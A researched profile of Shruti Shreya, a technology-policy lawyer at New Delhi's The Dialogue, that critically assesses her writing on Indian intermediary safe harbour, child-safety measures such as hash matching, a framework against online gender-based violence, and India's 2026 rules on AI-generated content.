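# Shruti Shreya: technology policy work at The Dialogue, New Delhi

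## Who is Shruti Shreya, and what is known of her career?

Shruti Shreya is an Indian lawyer who has worked on technology policy at The Dialogue, a research organisation in New Delhi. Her two subjects there have been platform regulation, meaning the legal duties of social networks, search engines and similar services, and the effects of technology on women. One signed newspaper article about changes to India's internet law can be confidently attributed to her, and a second on the same subject can be attributed to her with slightly less confidence.

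### Education and posts

The fullest short account of her is *Shruti Shreya*, a contributor page on Tech Policy Press, an American site about technology and democracy. It describes her as "a Gold Medalist lawyer by training". Indian universities usually give a gold medal to the student with the highest marks in a course or subject, but the page names neither the university nor the year, so nobody can check the medal against a graduation list.

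Shreya's first known post was a junior one, as a policy research assistant at The Dialogue. The job is listed in a note at the foot of *Why diluting internet safe harbour laws threatens both child safety*, an article in ThePrint that she wrote with her colleague Pranav Bhaskar Tiwari, then the organisation's programme manager for intermediary liability and encryption. The article dates from 2020 or the first weeks of 2021, as explained below.

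By the time of her Tech Policy Press biography, she had become Senior Program Manager for two teams, one on platform regulation and the other on gender and technology. The biography is undated, and the year of her promotion and any posts she held in between are unknown.

A second biography, on the Indian start-up news site YourStory, gives her the same senior title and describes her work as including research, outreach to Parliament and government, and training run with groups that work on the safety of women and children. Such outreach has a place in Indian rule-making. In a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, the government described the current rules for online platforms as the product of "extensive public consultations with relevant stakeholders", and policy organisations are among those who respond to such consultations.

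Contributors normally supply these biographies themselves, and editors seldom check every detail, so two outlets that give the same job title may both have got it from her. The title is still credible because ThePrint places her at the same employer, in the same field, some years earlier. The biographies are the only source for the medal and the training work.

Whether Shreya is still at The Dialogue is unconfirmed, since an old biography can stay online for years after its subject has changed jobs. There is weak evidence that she may have left. In 2025 The Dialogue ran a session on her subject, technology-facilitated gender-based violence (abuse aimed at people because of their gender and carried out or worsened by digital tools), at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. The programme entry, Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Day 0 Event 218 Building Digital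 Trust* (2025), lists Tiwari as moderator and the organisation's founder as a speaker, and does not mention her. But the speaker list had only three names, two of them from The Dialogue, so she could have been absent from it while still working there.

Other people share her name, so a page that mentions a Shruti Shreya is not good evidence about this one unless it also mentions The Dialogue or has some other strong link to her subjects.

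### The Dialogue

Kazim Rizvi founded and directs The Dialogue, according to *Kazim Rizvi*, a profile on the website of ITIF, an American technology policy institute. He is a lawyer who worked at the British High Commission before setting up the organisation, according to Berlin Science Week's speaker notes.

The Dialogue works on a wide range of policy areas. The introduction to its staff's column on the legal publisher SCC Online, *The Dialogue*, lists privacy, intermediary liability, online safety, internet freedom, encryption, financial technology, health technology, e-commerce, online gaming and the future of work. Shreya's two verticals cover only part of this range. Berlin Science Week listed Kamesh Shekar as head of both the AI vertical and the privacy and data governance vertical. If Shreya has worked on AI, she has come to it through online safety.

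The same introduction on SCC Online presents The Dialogue as one of the world's top ten think tanks "to watch out for" in a University of Pennsylvania ranking. The claim is fairly well supported. ThePrint's survey of Indian think tanks, *More visible, vocal, India's homegrown think tanks are booming, influencing debate, policy*, reported that "Dialogue India" stood ninth on the university's list of think tanks to watch in 2021. Being one to watch is a lesser distinction than being among the ten best.

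Much less is public about The Dialogue's funding. Its only backer on record is Bumble, the American dating app. In a press release, Bumble (2023) announced that it had supported The Dialogue's report on women's safety online, *#BreakTheSilo*, and would continue to support the consultations that followed. Bumble also states on its site that the report came out "with our support". Neither statement gives an amount. The Dialogue has no known published list of donors, so Bumble's share of its income is unknown.

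The gap is somewhat relevant to how we read Shreya's work. A dating app stores messages and photographs that its users upload, so its owner has a direct commercial interest in the rules on liability for users' content. An organisation that takes money from such a company while arguing about those rules would do well to publish its accounts. But nothing links Bumble's support to any article Shreya signed, and the first appeared well over two years before the partnership.

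### The law she works on

Much of her writing assumes familiarity with Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, 2000, which protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post. An *intermediary* is a service that stores or carries other people's content, such as a social network or a search engine. Lawyers call this protection *safe harbour*. According to RGNUL Student Research Review, an Indian law journal, the reasoning is that a company should not be liable for material it neither created nor controls.

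To keep safe harbour, an intermediary must observe "due diligence", which in practice means obeying the rules the government issues under the Act. It must also act quickly against unlawful content once it has *actual knowledge* of it. If it fails on either count, it loses this protection. This does not itself make the company liable for the post, but it allows a court to consider whether it is.

Shreya and Tiwari wrote in ThePrint that India modelled Section 79 on Section 230 of the American Communications Decency Act. The resemblance is limited. American courts have generally read Section 230 as protecting a platform even after someone has told it about an unlawful post, except in certain areas such as federal criminal law and copyright. In India, a platform that knows about an unlawful post can lose its protection, so a great deal depends on what counts as knowledge.

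For some years it was unclear when an intermediary had actual knowledge. Under the government's 2011 rules, a written complaint from an affected person could be enough to oblige a platform to act. The Supreme Court changed this in 2015 in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, named after a petitioner who is not Shruti Shreya. One of the lawyers who argued against the 2011 rules described the outcome on the Tech Policy Press podcast *The Sunday Show India cracks down on online expression*. Since the judgment, an intermediary has actual knowledge only when it receives a court order or a government notification.

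Suppose a woman writes on a social network that a local builder bribes officials. The builder presses the "report" button and calls the post defamatory. The network now knows about the post, but it does not have "actual knowledge" in the legal sense. It may remove the post under its own rules, but it keeps its safe harbour if it leaves the post up. If the builder then wins a court order for removal, the network must take the post down or lose its protection for that post.

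The Court's reason was partly practical. In a passage quoted by The India Forum (2022), the judges doubted that companies like Google and Facebook could decide which requests were legitimate "when millions of requests are made". In *Safe harbour protection*, Sachin Dhawan adds that a platform that risks liability over every complaint has little reason to study any of them. He cites research by the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, which found that platforms complied with removal requests without weighing their merits. In the example, the builder would have had the content removed with one click, whether or not he had bribed officials.

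This protection has since narrowed. New rules took effect on 25 February 2021, and the government told the Rajya Sabha that platforms lose safe harbour if they fail to meet their obligations under the rules. The government amended the rules in October 2022 and April 2023. The India Forum criticised the 2022 changes as against the spirit of *Shreya Singhal*, in part because they set up government committees to hear appeals on content complaints and gave neither the platform nor the person who wrote the post a right to be heard.

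An amendment in February 2026 cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content from 36 hours to 3, according to Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026). Further rules the government had proposed by April would also require platforms to follow official advisories, guidelines, codes of practice and standard operating procedures to keep safe harbour. If adopted in that form, the proposal would greatly weaken the 2015 judgment, because an official could put a platform's protection at risk without going to court or issuing a formal notification.

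### Signed articles

The article in ThePrint, written with Tiwari, is the only one that names her employer. It defends safe harbour against proposals to weaken it in the name of child safety. The page shows 21 September 2025 at the top, but this appears to be the date of the visit, not of publication. Another ThePrint article in the same format, *Stopping the encryption tsunami with legal straws*, shows a day in November 2025 although it was clearly written in 2021.

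The text itself gives better clues to its date. Shreya and Tiwari call a 2020 Delhi High Court order recent, and they discuss the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, a bill that American senators introduced in June 2020. They also treat India's new platform rules as a 2018 draft that the government was still considering, so they were writing before the final version came out in February 2021. This places the writing in the second half of 2020 or the first weeks of 2021.

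The other article, written with Fauzia Khan, appeared in the business daily *Mint* on 23 June 2023. In *The Digital India Bill should help us fight against gender injustice*, Khan and Shreya (2023) argued that the planned overhaul of the Information Technology Act was a chance to deal with technology-facilitated gender-based violence. The byline shows no affiliation for either writer, so the link to The Dialogue depends on the name and the subject. This is very likely the same Shruti Shreya, because the topic combines her two verticals and Rizvi made a similar connection four months later. In Bumble's announcement, he presented The Dialogue's framework on such violence as timely because India was "revamping our IT laws".

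Shreya may well have published more. Tech Policy Press has a contributor page for her, so she has probably written for it, but no article there can be matched to her. The same is true of YourStory. Her work might also have appeared in The Dialogue's column on SCC Online. The article in ThePrint draws on a study by The Dialogue of American safe harbour law, but Shreya and Tiwari credit that study to the organisation and not to any author, so it cannot be listed as hers.

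These two articles reflect only some of the research interests in her Tech Policy Press biography, which lists social media governance, internet freedom, online safety and "feminist technologies". The article on safe harbour fits the first three well, and the *Mint* piece also fits online safety. She has no known publication on feminist technologies, a term for tools designed around women's needs and interests. No signed piece describes her outreach to Parliament or the training sessions either, which is less surprising because people rarely publish articles about that side of a policy job.

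## What did she argue about platform liability and child safety?

Shreya's main published argument is that India should not weaken safe harbour to fight child sexual abuse material (CSAM). She and Tiwari made it in a ThePrint article in 2020 or early 2021. They argued that the threat of liability would push platforms to monitor their users, harming speech and privacy, and that the government should instead strengthen its investigators. They got several points of American and Indian law wrong. Their worry about a general duty to monitor is still well founded, but their case against hash matching, which finds copies of known abuse images, is much weaker.

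### The "ValueAd" label

ThePrint ran the article under the label "ValueAd Initiative", which very probably denotes sponsored content. Many pieces on ThePrint's *ValueAd Initiative* page promote a company or product, such as a perfume brand or a skincare range. ThePrint's *Code Of Ethics* requires sponsored features to be clearly labelled and to look different from editorial content, but it does not mention ValueAd. Vague labels like this are common in India. *Fooling the reader* (2021), an investigation by the media-criticism site Newslaundry, found that the *Times of India* marked paid articles as "Connect Consumer Initiatives". An official of the advertising industry's self-regulatory body told Newslaundry that words such as "initiative" may breach the body's code.

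Nobody has published a record of The Dialogue or anyone else paying for this article. It is safest to read it as advocacy by two employees of a policy organisation, and not to assume that an editor at ThePrint chose it on merit.

### The argument

The immediate target was the government's 2018 draft platform rules, which would have required intermediaries to use automated tools to find and remove unlawful content. Shreya and Tiwari started with how safe harbour helps ordinary users. A platform that is not liable for every post has no need to inspect posts before they appear, so people can speak without what they call "pre-censorship". If the platform loses its protection whenever it misses something unlawful, it has to check every post. They do not say so, but a company in that position will remove doubtful posts without weighing them, much as Dhawan described with complaints.

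They added a constitutional objection. The draft would let companies restrict free speech and privacy, which in their view only the judiciary may do.

As evidence, they cited FOSTA-SESTA, a pair of bills the US Congress passed in 2018. It removed some of the protection of Section 230 from sites that host advertisements for prostitution or sex trafficking. Shreya and Tiwari wrote that the law had put the people it was meant to protect in more danger. They expected two later bills, the EARN IT Act and the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, to fail in the same way.

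They also argued that India's problem was a lack of enforcement, not a gap in the law. The Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act (POCSO) already makes CSAM a crime, and the government had recently added Rule 11, which requires intermediaries to report such offences and hand over the material. They wanted the police, technology companies and universities to work together on better investigations, and they cited UNICEF and a UN special rapporteur for the view that children need privacy to be safe online.

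This last proposal has considerable merit, since a report of abuse achieves nothing if no officer follows it up. But many of the investigators' leads come from platforms that search for CSAM. In 2020 online companies sent more than 21 million reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house, which linked about 2.7 million of them to India. Many reports concern the same images, so these figures do not measure the number of children or offenders. They do show that adding investigators while reducing detection could leave the investigators with fewer leads.

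### Her objections to the Indian courts

Shreya and Tiwari gave three examples of what they called a "retrogressive trend" in Indian judges' decisions since *Shreya Singhal*, the 2015 ruling that a platform has actual knowledge of unlawful content only when it receives a court order or government notification.

In *Sabu Mathew George v. Union of India* (2017), the Supreme Court told Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to "auto-block" advertisements for tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, which Indian law bans because some families use them to abort girls. The companies had to decide for themselves what the law forbade. Shreya and Tiwari objected that the Court had refused, in *Shreya Singhal*, to make companies the judges of legality. This is a fair reading of the two decisions, but advertising is an awkward example for their argument because companies are paid for advertisements and can check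 them before running them.

Their second example was *In re: Prajwala*, a Supreme Court case about videos of sexual violence, in which a committee had recommended hashing. They accepted that hashing might slow the spread of these videos, but objected that it scans what users upload and that a government could use the same system to "stifle dissent".

The third was *Ms. X v. State* (2020), in which the Delhi High Court made action against CSAM a condition of safe harbour. Shreya and Tiwari called this "quite concerning" because criminal law already dealt with CSAM. Their objection was weak, because a platform with actual knowledge of CSAM already had to remove it to keep its protection. The order would be a real change only if it required platforms to act before a court or the government told them to, and Shreya and Tiwari did not discuss whether it did.

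### How well the legal premises hold up

Section 79 is closer to European law than to Section 230, so the claim that it is "modelled on" the American law is mostly wrong. Section 79 protects hosts only if they remove unlawful material once they know of it, a condition missing from the core sentence of Section 230, which Kamp quotes in *Don't "Think of the Internet!"*. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive also requires such removal. *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, compares Section 79's demand for neutrality with that directive. Tech Law Forum's *Traversing the Contours of Safe Harbour* describes the Indian and American approaches as opposite extremes.

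This difference matters because Shreya and Tiwari used the United States as a warning about what happens when a country makes exceptions to a broad immunity, but India's immunity was conditional from the start. CSAM is also a federal crime in the United States, so Section 230 was never a defence to federal charges over it. American law requires companies to report CSAM they learn of to NCMEC, but not to search for it. That combination would have supported the article's case better than anything it cited.

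In India the government can restrict speech as well as the courts, although Shreya and Tiwari described existing law as reserving that power for courts. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the government block online content on grounds such as national security and public order. According to *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India*, it sent 13,660 blocking orders to Twitter, now X, between 2018 and October 2023. The orders are confidential. An intermediary that disobeys one can be fined, and those responsible can be imprisoned for up to seven years. In June 2023 the Karnataka High Court dismissed Twitter's challenge to several of the orders. The view that judges should make these decisions does have plenty of support. Amnesty International (2026), for example, criticised the government's latest draft rules for executive control of content "without prior judicial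 oversight".

They also wrote that the 2018 draft would impose "criminal liability" on platforms that failed to monitor. A platform stood to lose only its safe harbour, and a court would still have had to find it liable for the content. When the Cambridge chapter came out, no platform had definitively lost such a case in India, partly because litigation there is slow. In one dispute, settling whether Google should stand trial for defamation took more than a decade.

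The article's clearest factual mistake is calling the Invest in Child Safety Act, an American bill to fund investigators, "recently-passed". Congress had not passed it. Senators introduced the bill in May 2020, it lapsed when that Congress ended, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021. The idea behind the bill may still be sound, but it was the article's only positive model and had not been tried.

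### The evidence on FOSTA-SESTA

Shreya and Tiwari referred to "studies" on FOSTA-SESTA without naming any. The best known at the time was *Erased* (2020), by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf of Hacking//Hustling, a group led by sex workers. They surveyed 98 sex workers who used the internet for work and 38 who worked mainly on the street. About 72% of the online group said their income had become less stable after the law, and about 34% reported more violence from clients.

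These are serious harms, but the survey cannot show how much of them the law caused. Its respondents were volunteers, many reached through activist networks, and it had no comparison group. American authorities also seized Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, a few days before the president signed the law, so sex workers would have lost their main source of clients that month anyway.

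There is better evidence that the law did little good. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once in almost three years. It also found that investigators had more trouble gathering evidence as the market moved to sites abroad.

The article was probably right that FOSTA-SESTA had backfired, at least for sex workers. It described them as the people the law was meant to protect, but Congress meant to protect trafficking victims, and much less is known about what happened to those victims. The example also applies poorly to CSAM, because closing an advertising site can push adults into more dangerous ways of working, while removing a photograph of a child's abuse does the child no comparable harm.

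The comparison with the two later bills was also only partly accurate. Shreya and Tiwari wrote that both would introduce "traceability" on encrypted services. The Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act would have forced companies to help the police read encrypted data, but the EARN IT Act would have worked indirectly. Stanford CIS (2020), an internet law centre, explained that the amended bill would have exposed providers to civil suits and state prosecutions over their users' CSAM. The fear was that a company facing lawsuits over messages it could not read would give up encryption.

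### One image under three rules

The article treats court orders, hash matching and general monitoring as steps in a single progression, but they work very differently. Suppose a user of an Indian social network uploads a photograph of a child being abused, and police in another country identified the same photograph as CSAM years ago.

Under a strict court-order rule, the network keeps its safe harbour until a judge or the government orders it to remove the photograph. It may act sooner under its own terms of service, as most large platforms would, though Section 79 does not require it to. Somebody has to find the image, report it and obtain the order, but nobody has to inspect other users' pictures. If another user later posts a copy, the process may have to begin again.

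With hash matching, the network's software turns each uploaded picture into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of confirmed abuse images. Tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA produce hashes that still match after someone has resized or slightly altered the picture. The network can block the picture and every later copy before anyone sees them. This greatly helps the child in the picture, who may be an adult by now and knows that strangers are still trading it. The method will miss new images that are not yet on the list.

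A general monitoring duty requires the network to look for anything unlawful, including material nobody has seen before, so the network needs software that guesses what a picture shows. Suppose users upload 100 million photographs a day, 1,000 of them abusive, and the software catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one innocent photograph in a thousand. Each day it will find 900 abusive images and flag about 100,000 innocent ones, such as a picture of a toddler in the bath. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that Google had closed the account of a father who had photographed his son for a doctor, and did not restore it after the police cleared him.

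The 2018 draft would have required monitoring for *all* unlawful content, which is even worse because software would also have to judge defamation and obscenity, where legality depends on context. The Centre for Internet & Society objected in 2019 that the draft moved the job of judging legality "from the state to private entities", and Shreya and Tiwari made the same complaint.

That complaint has little force against hash matching, because somebody has already judged the image before its code goes on the list. Their other objections are better. Hash matching processes every user's uploads, and a code does not reveal the picture behind it, so a platform could not easily tell if an official had added a political cartoon to the list. This is a much stronger reason to have independent people check the list than to have no list. Hash matching also cannot check end-to-end encrypted messages,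 which only the sender and recipient can open, unless the software runs on the user's own phone, and scanning there would be far more intrusive.

Some regulators put much more weight on protecting children. In *Protection of children should always trump protection of privacy*, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, agrees with Shreya and Tiwari that child safety and privacy are compatible, but complains that governments and companies have put privacy first "time and time again".

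### What Indian law did next

The final rules of February 2021 were narrower than the draft. They require social networks with more than 5 million registered Indian users to "endeavour" to use automated tools against CSAM, depictions of rape, and copies of material that a court or the government has already ordered removed. Platforms must keep the measures proportionate, have people oversee the tools, and review the tools for accuracy and bias. Critics of the draft therefore got much of what they wanted on scope, but proactive monitoring still entered the law. *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India* points out that no regulator checks whether platforms observe the safeguards.

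The 2021 rules also require large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message when the authorities lawfully demand it, including in CSAM cases. This is difficult on an end-to-end encrypted service because the company cannot read the messages. It would have to attach an identifying mark to every message, or keep a record of it, in case the police asked about one later.

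Tiwari returned to the subject in June 2021 with another colleague, Eshani Vaidya. In *Child safety and encryption* (2021), on SCC Online, they argued that tracing was incompatible with end-to-end encryption and asked the government to hold the rule back for consultation. They accepted hash matching more readily than Tiwari and Shreya had in the earlier article, distinguishing "limited use" of PhotoDNA on public or unencrypted data from the scanning of private encrypted chats. They repeated the mistake about the Invest in Child Safety Act, although the news report cited in their footnote calls it a "new bill". Shreya was not a named author, so the greater acceptance of hash matching cannot be attributed to her, and she has no known later article on CSAM.

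The largest change came from the Supreme Court's ruling in *Just Rights For Children Alliance v. S. Harish* (2024), an appeal about a man accused of keeping CSAM on his phone. The Court held that an intermediary cannot claim safe harbour unless it complies with POCSO's reporting provisions, including Rule 11. The company must remove the material and also report it at once to the local police or a special juvenile unit. Until then, platforms had typically reported to NCMEC in the United States, which passed the reports back to India. The Court now required them to report to both NCMEC and the Indian authorities. NCMEC's *India’s Supreme Court ruling both clarifies and complicates* argued against such duplicate reporting.

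Shreya and Tiwari had cited Rule 11 as proof that India could leave safe harbour unchanged, but the Court used the same rule to narrow safe harbour. A company's duty to report CSAM begins when it learns of an offence, which can happen through a user's complaint, so a platform can no longer safely wait for a court order for this material. The ruling does not expressly order platforms to search for it.

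Poor compliance brought the case back to the Supreme Court of India. In August 2026 the organisations behind it told the court that platforms were still failing to report CSAM to the Indian police and were even carrying paid advertisements for it. They asked for a central reporting portal and prompt police action on every report, which is close to the enforcement Shreya and Tiwari had wanted. At a September hearing, the judges gave the government one last opportunity to explain what it had done (Yadav, *Supreme Court gives Centre last chance to explain steps taken*).

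In its order of 15 October 2026, the Supreme Court of India examined the case for a national database of hashes and web addresses, along with safeguards such as notice to users and a way to complain. Fathima and Chandrashekar (2026) reported in *Supreme Court calls internet access a fundamental right for children* that the Court told the government to strengthen the detection and removal of abuse material, but rejected blanket limits on children's use of the internet. Tyagi (2026), one of the lawyers who brought the application, welcomed the order in *From First Click To Final Justice* as a step towards "enforceable accountability". The next hearing is due on 10 December 2026.

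## What is documented of her work on women's safety online and AI-generated content?

Shreya spoke publicly for *#BreakTheSilo*, The Dialogue's main project on women's safety online, but no record shows that she wrote it. Her views on AI-generated content come from two co-written articles in the magazine *Business Today*. In them, she supports broad principles for AI and continued safe harbour for platforms, but makes no specific proposal on deepfakes, labels or liability for what an AI system produces. India has since adopted detailed rules on such content that go well beyond anything she proposed.

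### Her part in #BreakTheSilo

The Dialogue published *#BreakTheSilo* in October 2023. Its main finding was that Indian organisations addressing technology-facilitated gender-based violence (TFGBV) worked separately and gave some parts of the problem far more attention than others. It proposed a "whole-of-society" framework that divides the response to abuse into six stages and gives each institution a part in them.

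The announcement by Bumble, which supported the report, quotes Kazim Rizvi, several public figures and a Bumble executive. It names no author and does not mention Shreya. She worked on gender and technology at The Dialogue, so she may well have contributed, but that is a guess.

APrIGF's *BreaktheSilo* (2024), a programme entry from the Asia Pacific Regional Internet Governance Forum, lists Shreya first among six speakers at a session on the framework on 22 August 2024. Her name is marked "Primary", which probably means she led the session or submitted the proposal. The other speakers came from Meta, Google, the Wikimedia Foundation, the Philippine group Foundations for Media Alternatives and the consultancy e-Worldwide Group.

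This is the only event where she is known to be named in the programme, and no transcript is known. According to the entry, current efforts concentrate on removing posts and prosecuting offenders, and often neglect the underlying causes. She was there to present this position, which is The Dialogue's, and her own remarks are unknown. She is also not known to have signed any submission to a government consultation.

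### One victim through the six stages

The stages are access, prevention, intervention, response and redress, recovery, and research. The public summaries give little detail about each stage, so the following case is only an illustration.

Suppose a stranger copies a photograph of Asha, a student in Pune, from her social media page, uses an AI tool to turn it into a nude, and posts the result. Like Asha, 92% of the women who reported deepfake abuse to Meri Trustline, an Indian helpline, were not celebrities, according to the Network of Women in Media, India. The share among all victims may be lower, since celebrities are more likely to call a lawyer than a helpline.

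*Access* matters before anything goes wrong. If Asha shares a phone with her brother, he may see the image first, and her family may respond by taking the phone away, leaving her no private way to get help. *Prevention* includes privacy settings that keep strangers from seeing her photographs, and AI tools that block requests to undress people. *Intervention* comes in the first hours, when a friend who sees the image can report it and not share it.

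In the *response and redress* stage, Asha complains to the platform, which removes the image, and to the police, who try to find the man who made it. *Recovery* may mean counselling, or help explaining the image to her college. For *research*, someone records, with her consent, what happened and how long each step took, so that others can see where the system fails.

The case also shows why coordination between police and platforms matters. Indian rules require a platform to keep removed material and related records for 180 days for use in investigations. If the police take seven months to request them, the platform may have deleted the evidence, even though it responded correctly on the first day.

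Some tools already work across institutions. In 2022, Bumble joined StopNCII.org, a service that helps stop people sharing intimate images without consent. Asha's phone would compute a hash of the fake, and the service would pass the hash to participating companies so they could block copies. Shreya and Tiwari had criticised hash matching because it scans everyone's uploads. StopNCII.org also depends on this scanning, but it is harder for a government to misuse because victims choose which images to add.

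The framework's weakness is that it is voluntary. The Internet Governance Forum programme describes it as defining roles for the police, platforms, judges, mental health professionals and others, but nobody faces a penalty for neglecting a role. If Asha's complaint goes unanswered, knowing who should have answered it is of little use to her. Fourteen civil society organisations and seven members of Parliament had endorsed the framework by the time of the 2025 programme. This shows support, although many of the organisations had taken part in the consultations behind the report and so were partly endorsing their own work.

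### The survey of 4,000 people

The Dialogue followed the report with a survey of 4,000 people across India, which it appears to have published in February 2025. Nothing links Shreya to the survey, which covered victims' experience of abuse, trust in institutions, barriers to justice, effects on mental health, and bias in AI systems. The Internet Governance Forum entry describes the findings as "groundbreaking" but does not include the figures, the authors' names or the sampling method.

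The sampling method matters more than the sample size. A random sample of 4,000 gives percentages accurate to within about 1.6 points. If the respondents came through women's organisations or an online advertisement, people who had suffered abuse would probably be overrepresented, and a larger sample would not correct that. The number of victims among the 4,000 also matters. If one in ten were victims, every figure about reporting to the police would be based on 400 people, with a margin of error of about 5 points even in a random sample.

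Another limit is that the framework came out more than a year before the survey, so the survey's data cannot have shaped its six stages. The data could still show which stage fails most often, which would be more useful than further endorsements.

### What Bumble's support implies

Bumble had an interest in the project. Its announcement includes a long paragraph on its own safety features, including Private Detector, an AI tool that blurs unsolicited nude images. A framework that spreads responsibility across society also suits a platform better than one that focuses on platform liability. This is a good reason to look closely at the report's recommendations for companies, but it is not evidence that Bumble altered the findings. Bumble does not say whether it reviewed drafts, and it has made no known statement about paying for the survey.

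The main finding also has some outside support. Equality Now's *Research exposes how women in India are being abused, shamed, and silenced* (2025) presents its study with Breakthrough, an Indian women's rights group. Victims described a slow, fragmented and under-resourced system. This support is only partly independent, because Breakthrough had endorsed *#BreakTheSilo*. The two organisations put more weight on stronger laws, faster removal and platform accountability, where a voluntary framework is weakest.

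### Her articles on AI

Shreya wrote the first *Business Today* article, published on 20 September 2023, with Ram Mohan Naidu, a member of Parliament who became India's civil aviation minister in June 2024. The byline lists her employer as The Dialogue and includes a note that the views are personal. It does not show what each author contributed.

Naidu and Shreya (2023), in *Envisioning ethical AI that promotes responsible content generation*, treated AI as both a cause of misinformation and a defence against it. Their evidence for the danger was uneven. They repeated an estimate that AI could soon produce 99% or more of all information online, without naming its source. They also cited a study in which nearly 700 people judged 220 tweets, and reported that false tweets written by a language model misled people more than human-written ones. The details match a 2023 University of Zurich study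 of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Its participants recognised 92% of the false tweets written by people and 89% of those written by the model. The effect was real but small, and today's models are far more capable.

As a defence, they suggested that AI could compare articles with trusted sources, assess their tone, and learn the patterns of known fake news. Comparing articles with sources is the most promising of these because it tests what an article claims, while the other two mostly test how it is written. A language model can easily write a false story in the style of a sober news report, so the evidence they presented about persuasive machine-written text counts against judging credibility by tone.

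Shreya had earlier argued in ThePrint against making platforms search for unlawful posts with automated tools. That is in some tension with her and Naidu's support for the "proactive identification of potential falsehoods" to limit their reach. The two positions can be reconciled, since she had opposed a legal duty and they were describing a useful tool. In one of the uses they described, experts also reviewed what the software flagged. But software that wrongly flags a true story harms its author just as much when the law doesn't require it. She and Naidu did not discuss such errors beyond a general warning about biased training data.

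Naidu and Shreya proposed regulation based on principles, drawn up with AI experts, academics and civil society, which would set out the responsibilities of everyone involved. Principles can outlast a particular technology, but one objection is that companies often endorse them and then do little. An IBM survey they cited supports this objection. About 80% of chief executives were willing to build AI ethics into their business, while fewer than a quarter of their companies had put such principles into practice. Naidu and Shreya concluded that companies needed "holistic support" from others, though the figures support binding rules with penalties at least as well.

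### Safe harbour in a new law

The second article, *Shaping a new Digital India under the new government* (Singh and Shreya, 2024), appeared on 19 June 2024, just after India's general election. It set out what the new coalition should do in six areas of technology policy. *Business Today* gave Shreya's title as senior programme manager, so she had been promoted since the first article. Her co-author, Kriti Singh, was The Dialogue's chief of staff and led its work on online gaming.

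They asked only two things of the government on AI, that it support Indian start-ups and listen to them when making policy. They also wanted any replacement for the Information Technology Act to preserve platforms' safe harbour in line with *Shreya Singhal*, while ensuring that platforms "take responsible action" on safety. They did not say what that action should be or what should happen to a platform that failed to take it.

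Critics have since attacked safe harbour on several grounds. Sahasrabuddhe (2026), in *Social media users also need a safe harbour*, says it is a product of the bulletin-board era and that India must revisit it. Its age alone is a weak argument against it, because the Supreme Court already had Google and Facebook in mind when it decided *Shreya Singhal*.

An article on Tech Law Forum makes a better case by proposing a duty of care modelled on European law, which would require large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In Asha's case, a regulator could ask why the platform kept recommending fake nudes, without having to show that the company knew about hers. India would not necessarily have to abandon safe harbour, because the European Union kept its own version for individual posts when it added these duties. A duty of care could therefore specify what "responsible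 action" requires, which Singh and Shreya do not.

Indian government officials have raised a more basic objection, the journalist Pramod Kumar Singh reported in *Govt vs Meta* (2026). They were asking whether Meta still counts as an intermediary when its algorithms decide what users see and it gives paid posts special placement. If it does not, preserving safe harbour for intermediaries would do little to protect the largest social networks.

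### How the 2026 rules compare

India amended its IT Rules in February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information". The term broadly means realistic audio, images and video that a computer has made or altered and that people could mistake for a real person or event. Platforms must label such material when it is lawful. The largest platforms must also ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, and use technical tools to check the answer.

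None of this would help Asha much. The man who posted the fake would probably lie in his declaration, and a label saying the picture is artificial would not undo the humiliation. Removal matters much more to her. The amendment gives platforms three hours to act on unlawful content, but only after a court order or government notification. For intimate images, including faked ones, a complaint from the victim is enough, and the platform has two hours to act. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a large platform that knowingly permits unlawful synthetic content, or fails to act on it, may lose safe harbour for that content.

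Shreya is not known to have commented on these rules. Labels fit the transparency that she and Naidu wanted, but the rules are far more prescriptive than the principles they proposed. The rules also leave out most of what worried them, because the definition covers only audio and visual content. The tweets in the study they cited were text, as are most articles on machine-written news sites.

The checks on users' declarations are harder to reconcile with her earlier opposition to monitoring. Rahul P., a research fellow at a law centre in Bengaluru, argues that the rules make platforms monitor uploads by threatening their safe harbour, and risk turning them into "speech police". Shreya and Tiwari made a very similar argument about the 2018 draft. Detecting signs of AI is a narrower task than detecting everything unlawful, but the software still has to examine each upload. The two-hour rule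 for intimate images is easier to defend because it starts with a complaint about a particular picture, and a wrongful removal usually does far less harm than leaving a fake nude online while the victim seeks a court order.

Neither of her articles deals with the company whose tool made the fake. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, point out that the Act defines an intermediary by what it does with electronic records that already exist. A social network that stores the picture of Asha easily fits this definition, but a generative AI system fits it poorly because it creates something new in response to a request. Outlook Business reported that by mid-2026 the government was examining whether AI companies should have the same protection as social media platforms.
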